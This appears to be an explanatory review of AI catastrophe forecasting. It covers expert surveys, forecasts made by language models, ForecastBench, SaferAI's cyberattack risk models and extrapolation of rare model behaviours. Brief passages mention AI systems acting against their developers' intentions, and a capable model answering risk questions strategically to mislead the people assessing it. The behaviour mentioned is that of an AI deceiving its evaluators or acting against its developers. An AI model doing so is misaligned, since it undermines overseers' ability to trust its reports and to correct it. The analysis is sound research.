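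The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 things that language models might be able to do by early 2026 and asked the experts to estimate the risk in each case. If models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems with laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high.

Most participants thought that models would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, a few months after the survey. The forecast of when this condition would be met was therefore at least five years too late. The tournament's forecasts of AI benchmarks also underestimated how fast AI would improve.

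Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5% for 2028. But an expert who imagines a model passing the test in 2026 may also imagine that AI has advanced quickly in every other way, and some of the extra risk may come from those other advances. Once a model has passed, the expert may also decide that the test was a worse measure of danger than it seemed. People often respond to AI results in this way, sometimes with good reason.

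Events are unlikely to show which figure is better. Even if 1.5% is correct and the risk stays constant, it would take about 245 years of outcomes to favour 1.5% over 0.3% by 20 to 1, by the method used earlier for forecasts of 1% and 2%.

The study is more useful for comparing policies. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with measures to stop users from getting around the models' safeguards and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. So the experts thought these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Even if all three figures were several times too high or too low, the measures would still look worthwhile, as long as the errors were similar.

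### Do the panels contradict each other?

When outcomes are missing, one can still check whether different groups' forecasts are consistent. The expert panel's answers imply about a 15% chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. In the MIT Delphi study, 272 experts from 37 countries gave a higher probability for what looks like a much worse outcome. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and the full results are in Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

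They put the chance of catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities", one of the 24 risks, at 21.5% by September 2030, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. "Weapons and cyberattacks" was next, at 21.0%.

The panel's probability should be higher than the Delphi study's, because any event that kills a million people also meets the panel's threshold of 50 deaths, and the damage thresholds are the same. A third forecast for comparison comes from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions.

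| Forecast | Harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | One event, 50 deaths or $100 billion | mid-2026 to 2031 | about 15% |
| Delphi experts, current practices | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% |
| Delphi experts, pragmatic mitigations | The same | 2025 to 2030 | about 12% |
| Metaculus users | AI malfunction, 100 deaths or $1 billion | early 2025 to 2031 | 75% |

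Different assumptions about policy explain part of the gap. The Delphi estimate of 21.5% applies if organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, it drops to about 12%. The panel's question didn't specify a policy response, and panelists presumably expected some response. The average of the two Delphi scenarios is about 17%, which removes more than half of the gap.

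How the answers were summarised could explain even more of the difference. The panel's figures are medians, whereas Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull far above the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, their mean was 16.2% but their median was only 5%. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%, and the panel's figure would be higher.

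The definitions also differ in ways the thresholds don't show. The panel was forecasting a single event, but Delphi experts could add up harm over five years. For example, if cybercrime losses reported to the FBI follow even the panel's slow-progress forecast, they will total roughly $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. An expert who blamed AI for 60% of that would reach $100 billion without any single large attack. Intangible harm, such as "authoritarian lock-in", can also reach the catastrophic level, so an expert who worried mainly about democracy could give a high estimate while expecting few deaths.

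The format may also explain part of the result. A Delphi participant with no idea of the answer might have put 20 of the 100 points on each of the five levels of harm, which is close to the reported 21.5%. The scale also had a gap between the "severe" level, which ended at $10 billion, and the "catastrophic" level, which began at $100 billion, so a participant who expected $50 billion in damage had to pick one or the other. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because an even spread gives an average severity of 3 out of 5, while dangerous capabilities averaged 3.49. Six of the risks also got less than 10% at the catastrophic level.

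The effect of selection is harder to test. Some of the Delphi experts had put themselves forward, and each rated only risks in their own field, where they may have been especially worried. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much selection can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A panel drawn from these two groups would have a median near 0.12% if sceptics were a slight majority and near 20% if they were a slight minority.

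However, superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts on the 50-death question, so they are not generally less worried. The two groups disagree mostly about whether AI could do something far worse than any technology has done before.

Several of these explanations could account for the gap, so the panel and the Delphi experts don't necessarily disagree about the actual risk. For the same reason, 21.5% is not a usable estimate of the chance of a single disaster. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold. The ranking of risks is perhaps more useful, but the intervals for most of the top five overlap considerably.

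The damage threshold seems to matter more than any of this. The Metaculus forecast of a 75% chance over seven years means about one event every five years, compared with one every 33 years on the panel's figures. The Metaculus question counts only malfunctions and sets a death threshold twice as high as the panel's. Both conditions should make qualifying events rarer, so the higher rate probably comes from the lower damage threshold, which is $1 billion rather than $100 billion.

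### Forecasts by language models

The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes forecasts made by AI. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which it describes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). At launch, AIRO used four language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute chooses the models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many AI tests, and allows one per model family. Every week each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. The published figure is the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

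The first results, from 10 September, were mostly about two to three times as high as the expert panel's. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Cause and deadline | AIRO | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

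The four forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two must therefore both be at least 4.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the other three. Less than two weeks later, the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford gave the figure for 2050 as under 5%. If he was citing a newer run, the median forecast had fallen by at least a sixth in that time, which is a large change for an event up to 24 years away.

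AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as cyber incidents, epidemics that people cause, and incidents in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The harm accumulates over the period, as it could in the Delphi study, so these forecasts are not directly comparable with the panel's 62%. The models also estimate how risk depends on AI progress. When the best score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was assumed to be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, their estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

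Four language models provide less evidence than four independent experts. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers, without web access, the question about extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. As Kauk says, the models probably agreed because they were repeating material from the same training data, including published surveys of experts, rather than working out the answer separately. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, and more expensive models gave higher estimates, about 13% for the most expensive compared with 7% for the cheapest.

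AIRO's models can read the latest expert surveys online before they answer. Their forecasts may then partly repeat the panel's, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right. The same problem applies when researchers use language models in place of experts inside structured risk models, as in *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

### What parity on ForecastBench shows

The institute trusts AIRO mainly because language models have become good forecasters. It runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that scores AI systems and superforecasters on their predictions of real events. In October 2025 the superforecasters still had a modest lead, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the institute had announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

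The test has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions ask how a regularly updated series will move, such as a share price or a count of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction sites, where people bet on or forecast events. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' answers. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Overall, its score and theirs were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.41), meaning a gap this large would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, because a small real difference would also go undetected.

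The institute also extrapolates its human scores from superforecasters' predictions that it last collected in 2024, and it had planned a new round for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that nobody has tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out chance or leaked answers.

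Copying is a more serious problem for anyone interested in rare events. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on some questions, and forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and after correcting for the number of tests, none did better, including the superforecasters. Matching a good market is useful, but for an event that has never happened there may be hardly any informed betting to copy.

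The scoring method can also hide errors. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had up to 30 language models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as epidemic cases. Each model gave five percentiles of the future value rather than one probability, so the researchers could score the whole range of each forecast.

In a simulated strategy game, models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did better on yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of +0.45) but worse at forecasting the full range of values at the longest horizon (−0.42). The more capable models detected the growth but extrapolated it too far, so their high estimates were far above the outcome. The same thing happened with American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, where the more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse 16 weeks ahead. When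 growth was linear, they kept their advantage even if a crash followed.

While forecasting Brazil's 1980s inflation, one model, Opus 4.6, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented solved the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation.

Cybercrime losses have been growing quickly, and a new law or a better defence could interrupt the growth. Forecasts of how bad AI incidents will get therefore have the same structure as the tasks on which capable models did worst. AIRO also picks its models by the index on which higher scores went with larger errors in those tasks. Its models are told what they are forecasting and can look things up, so their errors may be smaller. If they make the same mistake, their estimates of large losses will be too high, whereas the human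 forecasters in the tournament expected too little growth, so comparing the two sets of forecasts could be informative.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, starts from the idea that a probability has no authority by itself. If someone predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, and that a 10% estimate from forecasters is not a sufficient justification.

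They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is induction from similar past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. The choice of comparison group might change that estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution, but neither is evidence of whether humans will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

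The second way is deduction from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because their motion follows known physical laws and the record of past impacts is informative, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses that look like measurements.

Their objection is narrower than the essay's title may suggest. They think numerical forecasting is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose work he considers extremely valuable. They do not object to academic forecasts of extinction or to companies using such forecasts for private decisions. They also accept that the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree.

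This objection applies less to the panel's 62% than to AIRO's 6%, which concerns deaths on a scale with almost no precedent. Analysts estimating the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack or an infrastructure failure that kills 50 people can draw on smaller past cases, even if they disagree about which to count. The biorisk study falls in between, because there have been many epidemics but hardly any that people are known to have caused.

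The Delphi study is an example of the use that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and probably require safeguards. But the comparison with 10% depends on a scale whose thresholds the researchers consider imprecise. Their case for safeguards would be stronger if it relied on the specific ways harm could happen, which a critic can examine.

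In its case for AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people already use such estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, far above the panel's 2% by 2050 for a less extreme catastrophe. If no one collected estimates systematically, people would rely on those from whoever is most quotable. Repeated forecasts can also show whether risk seems to be rising, even if the level is wrong, provided that the models or experts make similar errors each time. AIRO is less likely to meet this condition because its models change as new ones overtake them.

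The forecasters' best argument is that they can be tested on smaller events. Harford is sceptical about exchanging probabilities of doom, but he sees an advantage in AIRO's lower thresholds, which start at around a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. We can observe losses of that size, and may learn something from them about larger ones. That would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection if forecasters who were accurate about small harms were also accurate about large ones. The tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, but most of its AI questions were about capabilities. Forecasts of incidents with a thousand deaths would be a more relevant test, although collecting enough of them could take many years.

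## How do structured risk models for AI work, and have they been tested?

The most detailed structured risk models for AI come from the organisation SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models estimate the yearly damage from each kind of attack and how much AI could add to it.

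### Six steps from scenario to damage

SaferAI's method has six steps: choose scenarios, build a model of each, set a baseline without AI, pick indicators of what AI can do, estimate how much AI helps, and combine the estimates.

Each scenario has an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers in the nine scenarios range from hobbyists who send fraudulent emails to the most capable state spies. Two scenarios involve gangs that use ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and left out those where they expected AI to make little difference.

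The model of each scenario multiplies four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities that each stage succeeds, because the attack fails if any stage fails. The stages include getting into a network and gaining wider permissions there. Murray and colleagues took them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds. They also considered attack trees, which resemble the fault trees engineers draw for reactors, but had too little data on individual networks to fill them in.

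The baseline figures came from law enforcement, security companies and case studies, and one expert reviewed each model. Much of the data was two or three years old, which suited a baseline because few attackers were using AI then. But the data had large gaps, since criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose that 100 gangs each attack 50 companies a year, and that an attack has four stages with success rates of 20%, 50%, 25% and 40%. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the baseline is

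100 × 50 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $10 million a year.

The indicators are scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. Experts use these scores to estimate uplift, which is how much AI increases an attacker's reach, number of attempts or chance of success. A typical question is how likely a gang would be to complete a certain stage of an attack if it had an AI that could solve every puzzle up to a given difficulty. Experts answer this for five levels of difficulty, and their answers form a curve that relates benchmark score to risk. When a new AI system comes out, an analyst can use its score to read the risk off the curve without convening the experts again.

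Suppose the experts think that AI at one of these levels would attract 50% more gangs, let each gang make 20% more attempts, raise the success rate of the first stage from 20% to 30%, and increase the damage per success by 20%. The chance of a successful attack rises to 1.5%, and the annual damage becomes

150 × 60 × 0.015 × $240,000 = $32.4 million.

No factor has grown by more than half, but the damage has more than tripled.

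### How the uncertainty multiplies

Because the model multiplies its factors, small errors in them multiply too. To track these errors, each expert gives a range as well as a best guess for each factor. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible damage.

Suppose the 90% range for each factor in the $10 million example runs from a third of the best guess to three times the best guess. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the 90% range for the damage is a factor of nine either way, from about $1.1 million to $90 million. If all four errors always go in the same direction, the range is a factor of 81 either way, from about $120,000 to $810 million.

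The average changes too. If the errors are independent and symmetrical in relative terms, half of the simulated results are still below $10 million, but the average is about $24 million, because a few very large results pull it up.

In each run, SaferAI draws all the factors from the same expert's estimates, so a pessimist's high numbers stay together. Otherwise it treats the factors as independent. SaferAI calls this a limiting assumption in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, its post about the models on the LessWrong forum. For example, a more profitable attack will attract more gangs, so damage and the number of attackers are likely to rise together.

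*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Modelling such links requires many more estimates, because experts would have to judge how strongly each pair of factors is connected. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

### Nine experts and one scenario

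SaferAI asked human experts about uplift in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. It invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in a Delphi study, and nine agreed. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving ranges and reasons. Superforecasters then led an online discussion, and the experts answered all 50 questions again. The study cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

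The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Disagreements about these quantities grew as the AI became more capable, but disagreements about probabilities did not. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas one expert can expect 20 gangs and another 200.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they consider the other experts equally well informed. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seem to have been overconfident or underconfident. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. These checks are useful, but all nine experts could agree, give sensible ranges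 and still be wrong.

The simulated damage results were so skewed that more than three quarters of them were below the average. A company that wants to know its most likely loss would need quite a different number from the model than an insurer that has to cover the average loss.

### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Those systems could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench detection tasks. The estimates were significantly higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the tasks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the scenarios.

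SaferAI chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so finding that AI helped in seven of the nine is not strong evidence that it helps most attackers. In eight of the nine scenarios, a language model estimated the uplift and a single human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The largest uplift was for hobbyists' fraudulent emails. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people, so the language model's general knowledge must have affected this estimate more than the benchmark scores did.

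The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are also doubtful. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference. In the invented example, the average was $24 million and the middle estimate was $10 million. Keeping the middle estimate but leaving out the uncertainty would make AI appear to cut the damage by nearly 60%.

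Murray and colleagues offer their results as illustrations, not forecasts, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think comparisons between scenarios could still help defenders set priorities. But those comparisons also rest mostly on the language model's answers, so their value depends on how accurate the model's estimates are.

### Language models in place of the experts

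SaferAI instructed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make estimates as five different kinds of security expert. For the scenario that human experts had also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If its figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 60% lower than the experts', the total would be about 6% of theirs. In the actual comparison, the estimated increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

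The language model also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI, even though the instructions specified that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

*Scalable Delphi*, which Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz published in February 2026 and later revised, describes a fuller version of this procedure. The five panelists are language models, each with its own persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They all receive the same evidence, and each gives an estimate, a range and its reasons. Another language model mediates between rounds.

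Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with two such panels, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other on Anthropic's Opus 4.1. The GPT-5.1 version cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study, so the repeat is not fully independent.

Both panels gave estimates close to the human experts' for most probabilities but not for quantities. The table shows the median estimates for attackers with the most capable AI. Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough number of attacks per year.

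| Estimate | Baseline | Nine experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two language models' estimates differ by a factor of almost 19, although both models' answers included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Sonnet 4.5's quantities were lower than the human experts', while Opus 4.1's were much higher. An analyst therefore can't correct for the error by adding a fixed percentage to a language model's estimates.

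The choice of language model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five independent experts, and an analyst who wants to gauge the uncertainty should at least use several models.

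Most members of a panel can also misread a question in the same way. For one question, the evidence provided was that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The human experts took the question to be about the $550,000. In each of the two panels, four of the five personas instead started from 30% of that amount, or $165,000. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the fifth persona initially answered $575,000, then lowered its estimate to $275,000 after the mediator told it that it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

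This supports both keeping written records and distrusting consensus. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, and could repeat the exercise at once. But they knew where to look only because they had human answers for comparison. A similar misreading could easily go unnoticed in the eight scenarios that only a language model estimated.

Jackson and colleagues see a further problem in using language models to estimate the risks of language models. The model making the estimates may share the blind spots of the system being assessed, and a more capable model might answer strategically.

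### Predicting benchmark scores and predicting attacks

Lorenz and Fritz could check one set of results in Scalable Delphi against known outcomes. They used Cybench, BountyBench and a third benchmark, CyberGym, which has 1,507 software flaws. They hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for the mean of the other agents' scores.

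These results are good, but the task is fairly easy, because a panel that is told one version of a model scored 38% and a later, better one scored 60% can make a reasonable guess about a version released in between. Without the names and descriptions, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym were negative. The largest error on CyberGym was for a hidden agent that was better than every agent in the evidence, which is the situation that matters most for forecasts of new AI systems.

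The correlation of 0.97 for GPT-5.1 on BountyBench partly reflects differences between the benchmark's three types of task. Most agents do far better at repairing flaws than at finding them, and predicting the average for each type, without considering the agent, gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was only 0.71.

The test showed that language models can estimate missing scores. It had no mediator and no second round, so it provides no evidence that the Delphi procedure improves the estimates.

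The panelists' ranges did worse than their best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained between 39% and 80% of the true values. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals, and the difference matters in a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose a modeller treats a range of a factor of three either way as a 90% range for one input, but such ranges contain the true value only half the time. If the errors have the same symmetrical shape as before, a true 90% range for that input alone would be a factor of about 15 either way.

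Even perfect predictions of benchmark scores would leave most of SaferAI's formula untested. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes. The number of gangs that take up ransomware because of AI depends on profits, arrests and what other criminals are doing, which no benchmark measures. Lorenz and Fritz therefore call their evidence partial, and support it by comparing their panels with human panels.

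Human panels are an uncertain standard, though. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts estimated how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with AI of different capabilities. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of one group's, but nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

### What has anyone validated?

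There appears to be no published comparison of an AI risk model's final risk estimates with observed losses. SaferAI says in its LessWrong post that it hasn't yet made one, and in September 2026 Jackson and colleagues still described AI risk modelling as lacking this kind of validation. Some of the models' inputs are measurements, including the benchmark scores and parts of the baseline. There is also evidence from a proxy task, which shows that language models can estimate missing benchmark scores.

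*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes SaferAI's method as validated through extensive application to cyberattacks. Applying the method nine times shows that people can carry it out, but doesn't show that its answers are right.

They also explain how events could count against a model. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, the modellers should look for the mistake. This makes the model easier to test than a statement that AI will "significantly" increase the risk, which hardly any outcome could refute. However, yearly totals are too coarse for this test. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. If one scenario accounted for 2% of a $20 billion total, or $400 million, a tenfold increase would add $3.6 billion, or 18%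 of the total. That is less than a typical year's growth, so an analyst would need separate records for that kind of attack to see the increase.

Such records are hard to get. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses a formula similar to SaferAI's: severity × probability × usage. It notes that public incident databases rarely, if ever, give exact costs. Insurers collect this data but usually keep it in private databases.

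*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sets out another model for insuring AI agents and comes closer than other 2026 work to testing such a model against real incidents. It compares the model's types of loss with 10,037 public cyber incidents, and 10,036 of them fit at least one type. The paper states that this is not evidence that the model predicts incidents. Any list of loss types that included "other" would fit all 10,037. The result shows that the model leaves out few familiar kinds of loss, but it doesn't measure how often those losses will happen.

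Even good loss records would test SaferAI's estimates only if conditions matched the assumptions of its nine models, which are that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. If losses turn out lower than predicted, the estimates may have been too high, or safeguards and better defences may have worked. Testing the estimates would also require knowing what the losses would have been without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to observe as attackers use AI in less obvious ways.

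Back-testing only the baseline would be easier. SaferAI could apply its model of ransomware without AI to a year before AI was widely used, as long as it had not used that year's losses to build the model. An accurate result would not show that the uplift estimates are right, but a large error would be a good reason not to rely on them.

Modellers can also vary each input to see how much the result changes, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. If doubling one number hardly affects the total, that number's accuracy matters little. Analysts can use this to find where more data would help most, but a model whose results barely change can still be wrong.

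### Does splitting up the risk improve the estimate?

The participants in Jackson's workshop doubted that adding detail is worthwhile when the data are poor. A model with dozens of factors can look more precise than a single guess, although each factor is also a guess. Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's LessWrong post, similarly suspected that experts would give better estimates if they were given a description of an AI system and asked directly for the annual damage. They can then allow for things that the formula omits, such as criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack, or companies spending more on security as losses grow.

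SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier. It also cited studies from 1988 to 1996, referenced in a textbook, in which splitting a question led to better estimates. It conceded that these studies might not apply to AI and that combining the narrow answers could cancel any gain in accuracy. It would like to try both approaches but hasn't had the time or money.

Fabien and SaferAI also disagreed about what it means when experts accept all the inputs but disagree about the total. Fabien argued that these experts must reject the formula, so a modeller who chooses it for them is hiding a large uncertainty. SaferAI thinks the experts may be imagining different attacks. Both could be right, and asking each expert for the total as well as the inputs would help to find out. If an expert's inputs multiply to $30 million but the expert expects $300 million, the modeller could then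 ask what the formula leaves out.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) combined expert judgement with a structured risk model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that spreads by itself between computers. They estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 worm, caused about $10 billion in damage. They also estimate that a worst-case version of NotPetya or WannaCry, another 2017 worm, could have caused around $100 billion, which is the expert panel's threshold. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters per round. They asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful tools that such a worm needs.

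In Halstead and Righetti's risk model, this raised the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk rose about three- to fivefold. The two results are broadly compatible, although they don't measure quite the same thing. They are also not independent, since the respondents had already read an earlier version of the report.

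The respondents mostly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed considerably about its causes, especially how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Such disagreements can cancel out in the total, so asking experts only for the total can miss them. Suppose one expert thinks that 20% of groups would release a worm and 5% could build one, while another reverses the two figures. If willingness and ability are independent, both would estimate that 1% of groups are willing and able, but the first has more reason to favour deterrence and the second to favour restrictions on AI.

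This is currently the best argument for structured models, and it holds even if the total is inaccurate. SaferAI's ransomware model is another example. The experts thought that without AI, gaining wider permissions was a bigger obstacle for attackers than moving between computers, but that with the AI of late 2025, moving between computers was the bigger obstacle. A company could use this to decide which defence to strengthen, though it would be wise to consult more than nine experts first.

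Omissions from a model are a more serious problem for anyone trying to show that an AI system is safe. Nine scenarios can't cover all cyberattacks, and SaferAI says that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. This holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, and they could be too high because SaferAI assumes that defenders do not adapt. Even an accurate total for nine scenarios would not show that the overall risk is below a legal limit.

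*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks and biological weapons to propose common limits for AI developers. It concludes that there is too little evidence about biological weapons to support a quantitative limit.

Risk models can also go out of date quickly. The median expert in the worm survey expected AI to give hackers the assumed level of help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos greatly improved AI's ability to develop such tools in 2026. SaferAI's "state of the art" results still refer to the AI systems of October 2025. Its curve relating benchmark scores to risk should make them easy to update, but once an AI can solve every task in both benchmarks, further progress no longer changes the estimate.

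## Can tests before release predict how often a model will misbehave?

SaferAI has no observed losses to compare with its estimates, but a developer can count how often a model misbehaves after release and compare the count with a forecast. Forecasting this is difficult because a test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send language models billions of queries a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion.

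### Extrapolating from near failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* how a developer can forecast a rare behaviour even if it never occurs in testing. Most of them worked at Anthropic.

A language model's answers vary by chance, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Queries with probabilities of 1% and one in a million may both get refusals when a tester tries them once, but the first is much more likely to cause a failure. The tester can calculate the probability that the model outputs a specific piece of text without repeated attempts, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

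The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

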